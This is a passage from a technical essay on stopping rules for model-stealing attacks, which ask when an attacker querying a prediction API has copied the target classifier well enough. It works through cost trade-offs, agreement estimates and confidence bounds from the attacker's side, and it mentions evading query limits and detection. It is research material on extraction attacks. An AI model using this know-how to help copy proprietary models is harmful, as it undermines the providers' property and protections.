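Most of these results come from SVMs, while the surrogates in model stealing are usually neural networks. With random forests, stabilising predictions and classification change remained among the best rules. With the small neural network, the rule that checks accuracy on the latest answers replaced stabilising predictions as the leading rule, partly because stabilising predictions failed to stop on the manuscript dataset, avila, which has twelve classes and only ten input features. Classification change then became the best choice in one of the paper's two cost examples.

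For eleven of the thirteen rules, the signal followed accuracy significantly more closely with the neural network than with SVMs. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues do not explain this difference, or why predictions on avila did not settle.

One plausible cause is variation between training runs, which could affect an attacker too. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target and the copy disagreed on more than 6% of test images even though they were trained on the same inputs. With ten equally common classes, a kappa of 0.99 allows only 0.9% disagreement. If surrogates retrained from scratch vary as much as those two networks did, the rule would never be met, however many queries the attacker made.

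An attacker could instead stop querying when kappa stops rising. Training noise would then limit kappa's highest value but would not prevent a stop. As with other change rules, however, the attacker may mistake a temporary pause for a plateau. Continuing to train the previous surrogate should also reduce the variation, but the predictions may then settle partly because the surrogate has become slow to change.

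### When more queries are worth their price

A rule that stops early saves queries but leaves more errors in the copy. To weigh these against each other, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compute a total cost

$$C = (1-a)mn + jl,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy at the stopping point, $j$ the number of labels used, $l$ the price of a label, $m$ the cost of one error, and $n$ the number of predictions the model will make in use. The first term is the expected cost of errors and the second is the labelling bill.

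Suppose $k$ more queries would raise accuracy by $\Delta a$. The bill rises by $kl$ and the cost of errors falls by $\Delta a \cdot mn$, so the queries pay for themselves when

$$\Delta a > \frac{kl}{mn}.$$

Suppose an attacker is considering 5,000 more queries at $0.001 each, for a total cost of $5. The attacker expects to make 100,000 predictions with the copy and loses $0.01 per error, so each percentage point of accuracy prevents 1,000 errors and saves $10. The queries are worth buying if they raise accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

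The next table compares this attacker with the paper's two examples: a hospital model that reads mammograms and an advertiser who selects potential customers.

| Use | Price of 1,000 labels | Value of one point of accuracy | Gain needed from 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | $13,600 | $36 million | 0.0004 points |
| Advertising | $1,000 | $400 | 2.5 points |
| Model stealing (the case above) | $1 | $10 | 0.1 points |

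For mammograms, where even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies more labels, the rules that stop late ranked among the best. Classification change and stabilising predictions ranked highest for advertising. The ranking also depends on how the comparison treats runs that never stop. When Pullar-Strecker and colleagues ignored those runs, maximum entropy seemed to do well, because only its results on one dataset counted. They therefore gave each such run the worst accuracy and highest label count that any rule had on the same dataset.

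ActiveThief's results show how much the price of a query matters. The figures here count every disagreement with the target as an error and use the attacker's costs from the table. On CIFAR-10, going from 25,000 to 30,000 queries cost 5 dollars and raised agreement by 4.13 points, worth about 41 dollars. Querying the other 90,000 images would have cost 90 dollars and raised agreement by another 6.63 points, worth 66 dollars. The first few thousand of these queries might still have been worthwhile, but querying all 90,000 was not. At Amazon's 2019 price of 0.0001 dollars per query, all 90,000 would have cost 9 dollars, so querying the whole pool would have been worthwhile.

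The attacker could instead buy all 100,000 predictions from the target for 100 dollars. The MNIST copy after 30,000 queries costs less than that, at 30 dollars for queries and about 18 for errors. For the CIFAR-10 copy, the errors alone would cost about 216 dollars. With these costs, stealing the CIFAR-10 model at that query budget makes no financial sense under any stopping rule.

The formula leaves out other reasons to stop, such as access limits and the risk of detection. It also assumes a fixed price per label. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, criticises traditional stopping rules for the same assumption. A language model's answers can vary in price, so an attacker would have to replace $jl$ with the actual bill.

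A bigger difficulty is that the attacker does not know $\Delta a$ before making the queries. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues adapted their cost measure from *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2007), which estimates the expected gain from more labels and compares it with their price. However, this method needs randomly chosen labelled examples, which improve the model less than well-chosen ones.

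Comparing successive surrogates' predictions is a partial substitute. If two surrogates disagree on a share $d$ of a set of inputs, their accuracies on that set differ by at most $d$. In the example above, if the surrogates before and after the latest 5,000 queries disagree on less than 0.5% of a representative stop set (fewer than 10 of 2,000 inputs), those queries were probably not worth their cost. The attacker can therefore base the threshold on costs instead of using a default such as 0.99.

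The reverse does not hold, because the surrogates could disagree on 5% of inputs with no gain in accuracy if the new labels are wrong as often as the old ones were. The test therefore tends to keep the attack going. It also measures only the effect of queries already made, and ActiveThief's CIFAR-10 results showed that a small gain can come just before a large one.

*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) takes a similar economic view, comparing three ways to decide when experts have checked enough automated wildlife detections. Rules based on the expected gain from more checks, or on how much the latest checks changed the conclusions, did better than standard tests of whether the model-fitting procedure had converged. The paper recommends treating stopping "as a decision problem rather than as a convergence diagnostic".

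### Why no threshold suits every task

Two attackers with different costs might want different thresholds for the same target. Even with identical costs, one threshold can have very different effects on different tasks. Zhu and colleagues used the same overall-uncertainty threshold on two tasks, and it stopped labelling after about 8% of the pool on the university web pages but after 70.47% on a set of six ambiguous words. Stopping there lost 0.9 points of accuracy on the words, far less than on the web pages.

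Results also depend on the classifier. When Pullar-Strecker and colleagues used an SVM on the same collection of 4,199 web pages with the same threshold, the overall uncertainty rule failed to stop in more than half of the runs. With the other classifier, it had stopped much too early. The results probably differ because the two classifiers produce probabilities on different scales.

A stricter threshold does not reliably improve accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the maximum-entropy threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the 302 ambiguous nouns, the share of the pool labelled rose from 68.6% to 81.8%, but accuracy stayed at 86.8%. With the expected-error rule on the web pages, the same change raised the share labelled from 10.9% to 17.9% and accuracy by 0.6 points. Whether the extra labels are worthwhile depends on their price, which the threshold does not reflect.

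Kappa corrects for the class shares, which is one reason a threshold of 0.99 worked on many of the SVM tasks, but that threshold is still a choice. On a spam dataset, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.97 reduced the average number of labels from 326 to 224 and the F-score from 94.57 to 90.91. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues note that each of the thirteen rules has at least one adjustable number and no obvious way to set it.

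In a newer comparison, *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) tested eight signals for deciding when a learner can stop retraining its model from scratch and continue training the previous version instead. They put the signals on a common scale and applied the same condition to each, switching once the signal had changed by less than a threshold for three rounds in a row. They ran the test 30 times with DistilBERT, a small language model, on six text datasets. Each run started with 200 labels and added 32 in each of 25 rounds.

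| Signal compared between rounds | Runs in which it settled | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent of the weights | 97% | 7.9 |
| Validation accuracy | 93% | 9.1 |
| Validation F-score | 90% | 10.0 |
| Concentration of features within each class | 67% | 12.4 |
| Validation loss | 43% | 13.4 |
| Size of the gradient | 40% | 8.5 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 33% | 5.4 |
| Distance between the weights | 0% | |

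The distance between successive sets of weights, which worked as a stopping signal for some linear classifiers, never settled. This supports the earlier doubts about using it for neural networks. The spectral exponent also comes from the weights, but it summarises the overall pattern of each weight matrix, so it can stay steady while individual weights change. The spectral exponent and validation accuracy settled most often, but an attacker would need fewer resources to use the spectral exponent because it doesn't require labelled examples.

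These results concern how to train the model, and labelling continued after the switch. The condition for switching would probably have ended the attack too soon if it had been used as a stopping rule. The two most reliable signals settled around rounds 8 and 9, but Omar and colleagues say the F-score converged at rounds 15 to 25. The signals also often rose above the threshold again after the switch on every dataset, though the new training method may have caused some of these rises.

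## Measuring agreement directly with test queries

The signals discussed so far come from the surrogate alone, and each can stop changing while more queries would still help. An attacker can instead measure agreement with the target by sending it random inputs, keeping the answers out of training, and counting how often the surrogate gives a different label. These test queries use part of the budget, but the attacker makes them only once and can reuse the answers to score the surrogate from every later round.

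Reusing the answers works best if the target always gives the same label to the same input. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies targets that do not, because they encode each input partly at random. The paper labels its test inputs once per run and plots how consistently the target labels the same input beside the surrogate's agreement with the target. Suppose such a target returns its usual label 95% of the time. A surrogate that always gives the usual label would then show only about 95% agreement, so an attacker waiting for 97% would probably never stop. Querying each input three times and taking the majority label would raise the limit to about 99.3% but triple the number of queries. An attacker who only wants to know whether agreement is still rising can use single answers, since the same unusual labels affect every surrogate's score.

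### How many test queries it takes

If the surrogate matches the target on a share $\hat a$ of $n$ random test inputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

| Agreement | Margin with 1,000 test queries | Test queries for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | ±0.9 points | 750 |
| 90% | ±1.9 points | 3,460 |
| 80% | ±2.5 points | 6,150 |

An attacker needs fewer test queries to measure agreement for a good surrogate than for a poor one. If the surrogate matches the target on all of 300 test inputs, the attacker can be 95% confident that it disagrees on at most about 1% of such inputs, because a surrogate with 1% disagreement would match the target on all 300 with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

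At a budget of 30,000, ActiveThief's 6,000 validation queries would give a margin of ±0.8 percentage points at 90% agreement, if the inputs were a random sample. The estimate would be slightly too high because ActiveThief keeps the version of the surrogate that scores best on those same inputs. After stopping, the attacker can train a final surrogate on all the answers, including those to the test queries, but then has no unbiased measurement of its agreement.

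The margin of error matters when the attacker sets a goal for agreement, as in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*. With 1,000 validation inputs and a 90% goal, a surrogate whose true agreement is 89% would still pass about one time in six. A cautious attacker would stop only when the measured agreement minus the margin of error reaches the goal.

The answers that the attacker collects for training cannot replace random test queries, because the attacker uses the surrogate to choose difficult inputs for training. Menden, Saleh and Iske (2024) show in *Bounds on the Generalization Error in Active Learning* that the true error is at most the error on the chosen inputs, plus the distance between the distribution of chosen inputs and the real one, plus terms for the flexibility of the model and the number of labels. Collecting more labels does not by itself reduce the distance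 term, which is zero for random test inputs.

### Comparing two surrogates on the same inputs

To decide whether to continue, the attacker mostly needs to know how much the latest queries improved the surrogate. Suppose agreement rises from 88% to 90%. If the attacker measured the old and new surrogates on separate sets of 1,000 inputs, the margin of error on the difference would be ±2.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

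Using the same 1,000 inputs for both is more precise. Let $b$ be the share of inputs on which only the new surrogate matches the target, and $c$ the share on which only the old one does. The gain is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the new surrogate corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 20 new ones, then $b$ is 4%, $c$ is 2%, and the margin is ±1.5 points, so the two-point gain is now distinguishable from zero. The other 940 inputs, which both surrogates get right or both get wrong, add almost no noise to the comparison.

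*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which is large when two models succeed and fail on the same inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no further data. Successive surrogates should benefit more than unrelated models because they share most of their training answers.

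Detecting small gains still takes many test queries. If the two surrogates again differ in whether they agree with the target on 6% of inputs, measuring the gain to within ±1 point takes about 2,300 test queries when both are tested on the same inputs, or about 7,200 for each surrogate on separate inputs. An attacker applying the one-point rule to ActiveThief would therefore need more than 1,000 test queries.

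An attacker can measure the gain between two surrogates with fewer queries by querying only the inputs on which they differ, because where they give the same label, the target's answer cannot favour either. Suppose they differ on 8% of 10,000 random inputs, with exactly one matching the target on 6% and neither matching it on 2%. Then 800 queries reveal the exact difference in agreement on all 10,000 inputs, and estimate the difference for the distribution they were drawn from with a margin of ±0.5 points. But the method does not estimate how often either surrogate agrees with the target, and the attacker needs new answers for each new pair of surrogates.

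### The price of looking after every round

A 95% margin has a 5% chance of missing the true value in each measurement, so the chance of at least one miss across twenty independent measurements is 64%. An attacker who stops at the first good score is therefore likely to pick one that is too high by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that covers repeated looks. For a test set of size $n$ and a surrogate that the attacker trained without it,

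$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat a - a| \ge t\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2nt^2},$$

where $a$ is the true agreement. With $k$ surrogates, the chance that any of the estimates is off by $t$ or more is at most $k$ times as large. This step is called a union bound. To keep the total chance of error below $\delta$, the attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

Measuring agreement to within ±2 points at 95% confidence takes about 4,610 test queries for one look, 8,360 for twenty looks, and 10,370 for a hundred. The first look requires far more queries than any later look adds, because the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of looks, $k$.

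These figures are cautious because the inequality makes no assumption about the level of agreement. At 90% agreement, the usual approximation requires only 860 test queries for one look, and about 2,060 for twenty with the same correction. The correction is also cautious, because models that err on the same images give the attacker fewer independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) examined 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that all of them got the same 27.8% of the test images right and the same 4.7% wrong. Under an added assumption about how the models' errors relate, the paper calculates that researchers could evaluate $10^8$ models on that test set without overfitting to it.

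The union bound applies only if the attacker uses the test scores for nothing except deciding when to stop. An attacker can easily break this condition by using the scores to adjust the training or choose the next queries, because later surrogates then depend on the test answers. ActiveThief uses its validation set to choose which version of the surrogate selects the next batch, so that set does not meet the condition.

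Another kind of repeated looking occurs when the attacker keeps one surrogate and adds test queries until the result seems clear. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, so the attacker can stop at any point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one, with the margin after $n$ samples set to

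$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of error is at most $\delta$ however long the attacker continues. Reaching ±2 points this way takes about 31,100 test queries, nearly seven times as many as a single planned check. If the attacker checks only after every 1,000 queries and divides $\delta$ among those checks in the same way, 12,000 queries are enough.

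This kind of confidence sequence applies to one fixed surrogate, whereas an attack produces a new one each round. But the attacker can also divide $\delta$ among the rounds, which helps if they do not know in advance how many there will be. The twentieth round then requires 12,720 test queries for ±2 points instead of 8,360.

### Random samples in place of equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a way for a learner to ask whether it has finished. In an equivalence query, the learner submits its current hypothesis and receives either a yes or a counterexample, which is an input that the hypothesis labels wrongly. Equivalence queries would give a model-stealing attacker a perfect stopping rule, but none of the prediction services that Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined offered them.

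Angluin also showed how to replace equivalence queries with random samples. Instead of the $i$-th equivalence query, the learner draws up to

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

labelled inputs at random. If the hypothesis gets one wrong, the learner treats it as the counterexample and carries on learning. If it gets them all right, the learner stops. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes the $i$-th test with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le \delta/2^i$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner never stops with a hypothesis that bad.

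With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, the first test takes up to 74 queries and the twentieth up to 338. Most failed tests end much sooner. A surrogate that disagrees with the target on 20% of inputs produces a counterexample after five queries on average.

The later tests are longer than they need to be. In *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) allow the $i$-th test an error probability of $\delta/(i(i+1))$ instead of $\delta/2^i$, so its length grows with $\ln i$ instead of $i$. In the example, this makes the tests shorter from the fifth onwards and reduces the twentieth to 181 queries. The maximum total over twenty tests falls from about 4,120 queries to 2,960. They tried both versions on learning which attributes of 101 animals imply others. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the change reduced the number of queries from 248,305 to 45,836, although part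 of the reduction came from needing fewer rounds.

Angluin's method draws new samples for every test instead of reusing a test set. This is necessary because the learner trains on the counterexamples, so its next hypothesis depends on the old samples. The advantage is that the answers help the learner improve as well as test it.

The method works well for targets that the learner can identify exactly, such as a logical formula, but poorly for neural networks. One counterexample can rule out many formulas but may hardly change a network trained on thousands of answers. A more serious problem is that a single disagreement fails the test. ActiveThief's MNIST surrogate disagreed with the target on 1.46% of test images even after the whole pool had been queried. If random inputs were equally difficult, it would pass the 74-query test only about a third of the time, although its disagreement rate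 is well below the 5% limit. The CIFAR-10 surrogate, with 15.01% disagreement at its ceiling, would pass about six times in a million. An attacker who demands a perfect score may therefore continue long after the surrogate has converged.

### Predicting whether the next query is worth its price

An attacker could also use random answers to predict how much more the surrogate will improve. In *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn minimise

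$$\text{expected error} + \gamma \times \text{number of labels},$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of a label divided by the cost of being wrong on every prediction. This is the same trade-off as in the cost formula used to compare the thirteen stopping rules, but here it decides when to stop during the labelling.

Their algorithm, OBSV, assumes that the error after $t$ labels follows a curve

$$r_t = r_\infty + (r_0 - r_\infty)\,h(t),$$

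where $r_0$ is the error of random guessing, $r_\infty$ is the unknown final error, and $h(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0. It considers three shapes for $h$: $\sqrt{\kappa/(t+\kappa)}$, $\lambda/(t+\lambda)$ and $\beta^t$, each with many possible values of its constant. In every round the algorithm:

1. labels a random input and checks whether the current classifier was right;
2. uses the result to update the probability of each curve and each final error;
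3. predicts the error after the next one or two labels;
4. stops if the expected improvement is worth less than the labels cost, and otherwise adds the new labels to the training data.

(The printed listing has the inequality in the last step reversed, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

For a ten-class target, $r_0$ is 90%, and this example assumes a final disagreement of 10%. The attacker from the earlier cost example pays 0.001 dollars per query and would lose 1,000 dollars if every prediction were wrong, so $\gamma$ is one in a million. If $h(t) = 20/(t+20)$, querying stops being worth the price after 3,980 queries, when disagreement is 10.4%. If $h(t) = \sqrt{20/(t+20)}$, it stops being worth the price after about 14,700 queries, when disagreement is 13%. Both surrogates have the same initial and final disagreement, but their best stopping points differ by a factor of nearly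 four. An attacker cannot know beforehand which curve applies, so OBSV weighs the curves by how well they fit the mistakes it has observed.

This works only if the observed mistakes come from random inputs. A surrogate that chooses difficult inputs may be wrong on half of each batch even while its overall error is falling, and OBSV would then overestimate that error. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn therefore split the pool in two and take one random and one actively chosen input per round. They use the random input first to test the classifier and then to train it, so no label is used only for testing. But half the labels are then less informative than they could be, and the paper gives no method for finding a better ratio.

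The experiments compared OBSV with an oracle that used a separate test set to find the stopping point with the lowest total cost in each run. The classifier combined 100 very simple decision rules, and the tasks were diagnosing breast cancer and detecting spam. OBSV's stopping times rose and fell with the oracle's as the price of labels changed, but OBSV usually stopped earlier. With random sampling, its extra cost in most runs was at most about half the oracle's cost on spam, but two to five times the oracle's cost on the much smaller cancer dataset. Mixed sampling reached its lowest error on spam with about 1,300 labels, compared with 2,400 for random sampling. But when OBSV decided when to stop, the difference in total cost between the two sampling methods was mostly insignificant. An attacker with cheap queries may therefore find it acceptable to choose half of them at random in order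 to use a principled stopping rule.

### Guarantees for data that the learner chose itself

A theorem that bounds the surrogate's error from its training data could in principle remove the need for separate test queries. The usual theorems assume that all the training data is random, but in active learning the learner chooses some of it. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) proves a bound that allows the learner to choose its data and remains valid at any stopping time.

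Their bound starts from $n$ random labelled inputs, to which the learner then adds others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every iteration $T$ simultaneously,

$$\text{true loss} \le \text{training loss} + \text{initial gap} + \text{reciprocal gap}_T.$$

The initial gap reflects how far the random sample may be from the real distribution. The reciprocal gap is an upper bound on how far the learner's choices have moved the data since then, and it grows with $T$. A learner can stop before the sum of the two gaps exceeds a tolerable limit.

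Besides the random initial sample, the theorem has two conditions. A small change in an input or label must cause only a small change in the loss, and a small change in the training data must cause only a small change in the data at the next iteration. Querying the most uncertain inputs can break the second condition, because a tiny change in the surrogate can put a different input at the top of the ranking. An attacker would have to smooth the selection first. Neither condition requires the target's answers to be correct, so the bound holds even if the target deliberately returns wrong answers. Rodemann and Bailie acknowledge that the bound is loose when the answers are correct.

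Their worked example shows how loose it can be. A simple classifier predicts pipeline failures from two features. It starts with 10,000 random labels and adds its own predictions as labels, one at a time. After 100 additions, the initial gap is 0.163 and the reciprocal gap is 0.015, totalling 0.179. To keep the total below 0.2, the learner must stop before iteration 240. But the loss can only range from about 0.37 to 1.17, so a gap of 0.2 covers a quarter of that range.

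Direct testing gives a much tighter bound from the same labels. If the learner held 5,000 of the 10,000 labels out of training, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over 240 models would bound the gap between test loss and true loss at 0.024. ActiveThief's seed at a budget of 30,000 has only 3,000 random labels. With that many, the theorem's initial gap alone would be 0.244, already above the 0.2 limit, so the learner could not add any inputs.

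More features make this worse. By the same calculation as in the example, halving the initial gap takes $2^d$ times as many random labels, where $d$ is the number of features plus one for the label. That is 8 times as many with two features, 1,024 times as many with nine, and a 237-digit multiple with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The bound's two gaps also never shrink as the learner adds data, so they limit how long the learner can safely continue, whereas the attacker wants to know when more data stops being useful. Rodemann and Bailie prove another version that needs only the condition on the loss. It compares the learner with the best possible model of its type and includes a term for the increase in loss on the initial sample since the first model. The first model minimises that loss, so the increase is never negative. The guarantee for a later surrogate can therefore never be better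 than the one for the surrogate trained on random answers alone, even if thousands of well-chosen queries have improved the later surrogate.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

Every guarantee here holds only for the distribution the random inputs came from. In Rodemann and Bailie's theorem, that is the distribution of the initial sample. Testing on random inputs from the pool therefore gives no guarantee about agreement in the target's own domain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the target's data distribution at all. Such an attacker cannot draw a suitable test set, however many queries they make.

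A surrogate can agree with its target more often than the attacker's test queries indicate. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) studied the theft of text classifiers built on the language model BERT, using surrogates trained on random words or Wikipedia text. It reports that agreement was lower on new inputs of those kinds than on the target's own development set, so an attacker who tested on them would have underestimated the copy.

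Even a test set from the right distribution can miss rare cases. Oksuz and colleagues note that a copy of a decision tree can agree closely with the target on ordinary data while missing whole branches. If a branch applies to one input in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 contains no example of it 37% of the time. Some researchers therefore also measure agreement on points spread evenly over all possible inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measured agreement both ways for copies of random forests trained on criminal-justice records and found that the two figures were often close. Using evenly spread points is practical for a table with a few columns, but if the inputs are photographs, nearly all the points would look like random noise.

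## When real unlabelled data is scarce

Psathas warned that an attacker with few real images might never meet the entropy rule's stopping condition, because the pool can run out before the signal settles. Scarce data can also make a stopping rule's signal settle for the wrong reason, either because the attacker has used up the hard inputs or because the pool is easier than the target's own domain. The attacker will notice running out of inputs, but the other two cases look just like convergence.

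No published experiment seems to have tested a stopping rule for model stealing on a deliberately restricted pool. Psathas used all 60,000 training images of each dataset. The nearest test is the weight-stability experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whose attacker made up every input instead of drawing from a pool. That experiment covered only linear classifiers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary labelling tasks and from attacks that used no stopping rule.

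### The pool runs out first

In the worked example for the entropy rule, α = 0.01 ended the attack after 7,000 queries. An attacker with only 5,000 images would have run out while the entropy was still falling by 0.06 nats per round.

The rule would not have misled this attacker, because more images of the same kind would probably still have improved the surrogate. Oliynyk and colleagues show in *Attackers Can Do Better* how large that improvement can be. When they queried the most accurate of three CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-10 images, one type of surrogate reached 82.68% agreement with it after 1,000 queries, 92.31% after 10,000 and 95.44% after 45,000. An attacker with only 1,000 of these images would have ended 12.76 points below the 45,000-query result, whatever stopping rule they used.

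If a level rule never stops the attack, its threshold may have been unreachable from the start. In the comparison by Pullar-Strecker and colleagues, the overall-uncertainty rule never stopped on the manuscript dataset, although the pool held more than 10,000 inputs. A change rule's failure to stop is better evidence that the surrogate was still changing.

A small pool also leaves few rounds in which to detect convergence. The stabilising-predictions rule averages over three pairs of successive surrogates, so it needs at least four surrogates, which means 4,000 inputs with batches of 1,000. Smaller batches would give more rounds, but choosing queries well is difficult with so few answers. In tests with generated images, Oliynyk and colleagues found that active learning did not reliably beat random selection at budgets of 1,000 and 5,000. They suggest that the seed may have been too small for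 the surrogate to learn which inputs were valuable. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, the 2021 paper on attackers with little prior knowledge, considers an attacker with as few as 20 unlabelled images, too few for any of these rules.

An attacker with a small pool usually loses little by querying all of it. At Amazon's 2019 price, 5,000 queries cost 50 cents, so even a perfect stopping rule would save less than that. Stopping early is more useful if the provider limits queries or watches for suspicious traffic.

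### The hard inputs run out

As described earlier, the average entropy of the remaining pool can fall just because the attacker has queried the hardest inputs. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the remaining pool that goes into the next batch, $h$ the pool's average entropy and $h_B$ the batch's. With an unchanged surrogate, removing the batch lowers the average by

$$\frac{\varphi\,(h_B - h)}{1-\varphi}.$$

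If a pool has 1,000 inputs with an entropy of 1.2 nats and 4,000 with an entropy of 0.1 nats, the average is 0.32. Each round, the attacker queries the 500 inputs with the highest entropy and removes them from the pool. The average over the remaining inputs falls by 0.098 after the first round and by 0.122 after the second. It doesn't change after the third, because all the inputs left have an entropy of 0.1. With any α in Psathas's recommended range, a change rule would continue through the first two rounds and stop after the third, even though the surrogate stayed the same throughout.

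A small pool makes the problem worse because each batch removes a larger share of it. In a pool ten times as large with the same mix, the first batch would lower the average by only 0.009.

In *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification*, Kurlandski and Bloodgood (2022) measured how this bias affected several stopping rules. They trained linear support vector machines on tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts and detecting spam. In each round, they labelled another 0.5% of the data, choosing the inputs closest to the boundary between classes. They computed the signals on three stop sets: a fixed random half of the training data, the remaining pool, and the batch just chosen for labelling.

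Besides the stabilising-predictions rule, they tested two rules based on the classifier's average confidence. The declining-confidence rule stops when confidence falls three times in a row. The non-increasing-confidence rule also counts rounds in which confidence stays level. The table gives the average share of the data labelled when each rule stopped, followed by the F-score.

| Rule | Fixed random set | Remaining pool | Latest batch |
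|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising predictions | 8.5%, F 86.5 | 7.7%, F 86.3 | |
| Declining confidence | 18.2%, F 79.4 | 86.0%, F 80.1 | 74.7%, F 78.0 |
| Non-increasing confidence | 10.4%, F 75.4 | 47.0%, F 76.3 | 27.3%, F 71.0 |

The first row covers five datasets and the others six, so the F-scores are comparable only within a row. (On the same six datasets, stabilising predictions with the fixed set scored 80.9, higher than either confidence rule with that set.)

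The inputs left in the pool are easier, so successive classifiers agree on them sooner. This bias made the stabilising-predictions rule stop slightly early, after 1,899 labels on average instead of 2,044. The pool's shrinking size was not the main cause, since between 85% and 96% of the data was still unlabelled when the rule stopped.

The confidence rules stopped much later when the stop set was the remaining pool than when it was the fixed set. As hard inputs leave the pool, the average confidence on the rest keeps rising, which hides the decline or plateau that triggers these rules. On one spam dataset, the declining-confidence rule stopped after 10,337 of 10,351 emails had been labelled with the remaining pool, compared with 2,111 with the fixed set. A biased stop set can therefore cause the pool to run out. The latest batch was no better as a stop set. The non-increasing-confidence rule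 then stopped after 2.3% of the newsgroup data, with an F-score of 48.8 instead of the 72.5 from labelling everything, but after 74.2% of another spam dataset.

These results also cast doubt on whether holding back 500 inputs, as Pullar-Strecker and colleagues did, guards against this bias. The reserve was almost a third of their smallest pool but less than 2% of the largest. Kurlandski and Bloodgood found a bias while most of the data was still unlabelled, so holding back the last few inputs probably does not remove it.

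A fixed random stop set is the obvious remedy, and it doesn't have to reduce the number of inputs available for training. In the experiments by Kurlandski and Bloodgood, the learner could still have inputs from the stop set labelled. That creates a different problem in a small pool, however. Once the surrogate has trained on an input, its prediction there will usually stay close to the target's answer. Suppose two successive surrogates both reproduce every answer they trained on and differ on a share $d$ of other inputs. If they have both trained on a share $s$ of the stop set, they differ on about

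$$(1-s)\,d$$

of the whole set. With half the set queried, a 2% disagreement on new inputs shows up as 1%, and the measured disagreement approaches zero as the attacker uses up the pool. In practice it may fall faster, because the attacker queries the hardest inputs first.

This hardly affected Kurlandski and Bloodgood's results for stabilising predictions, since the rule stopped after using less than a tenth of the data on average. An attacker who expects to query most of a small pool should set aside some inputs and never query them, although this leaves fewer answers for training the surrogate.

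### The pool is easier than the target's domain

A fixed random sample of the pool can mislead an attacker because the pool itself may not represent the inputs the target handles. Oliynyk and colleagues measured how large this problem can be, using three CIFAR-10 targets that returned only their top label. One was SimpleNet, a fairly small network with 91.76% accuracy. The other two used a larger design, ResNet-34. The one that started from random weights reached 93.61%, and the one that started from weights trained on ImageNet reached 97.14%.

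Oliynyk and colleagues gave the attacker one of three datasets: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 photographs of the same kinds of object, or images generated by Stable Diffusion. They split each dataset into 45,000 images for training surrogates and 5,000 for validation. They used budgets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 queries, which apparently exclude the queries needed to measure agreement on the validation images. They tested each surrogate on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images, which an actual attacker would not have.

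The table compares the two measurements of agreement for attacks on SimpleNet. The surrogates were ResNet-18 networks, which also started from ImageNet weights.

| Queries | Generated images: validation | Generated images: real test | CINIC-10: validation | CINIC-10: real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.66% | 65.86% | 66.28% | 68.76% |
| 5,000 | 89.76% | 70.55% | 70.34% | 79.41% |
| 10,000 | 89.82% | 72.86% | 72.20% | 83.23% |
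| 20,000 | 90.22% | 76.42% | 74.01% | 85.40% |
| 45,000 | 90.80% | 78.78% | 76.02% | 87.83% |

With generated images, validation agreement rose by only 2.14 points between the smallest and largest budgets, while agreement on real images rose by 12.92 points. An attacker who wanted 88% agreement would have stopped after 1,000 queries, believing the surrogate had reached the goal, when its agreement on real images was 65.86%.

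A change rule would have done better, but it would still have stopped the attack too early. If the attacker stopped when the next larger budget added less than one point to validation agreement, the attack would have ended at 10,000 queries, because going from 5,000 to 10,000 added 0.06 points. A budget of 45,000 would have added another 5.92 points on real images.

With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated the surrogate. At 45,000 queries, validation agreement was 76.02%, but agreement on real test images was 87.83%. An attacker aiming for 80% validation agreement would have used all 45,000 queries without reaching it, although the surrogate had passed 80% on real images by 10,000 queries. The one-point rule would have worked better here. Validation agreement rose by at least 1.81 points at every step, so the attacker would have continued, and agreement on real images also kept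 rising.

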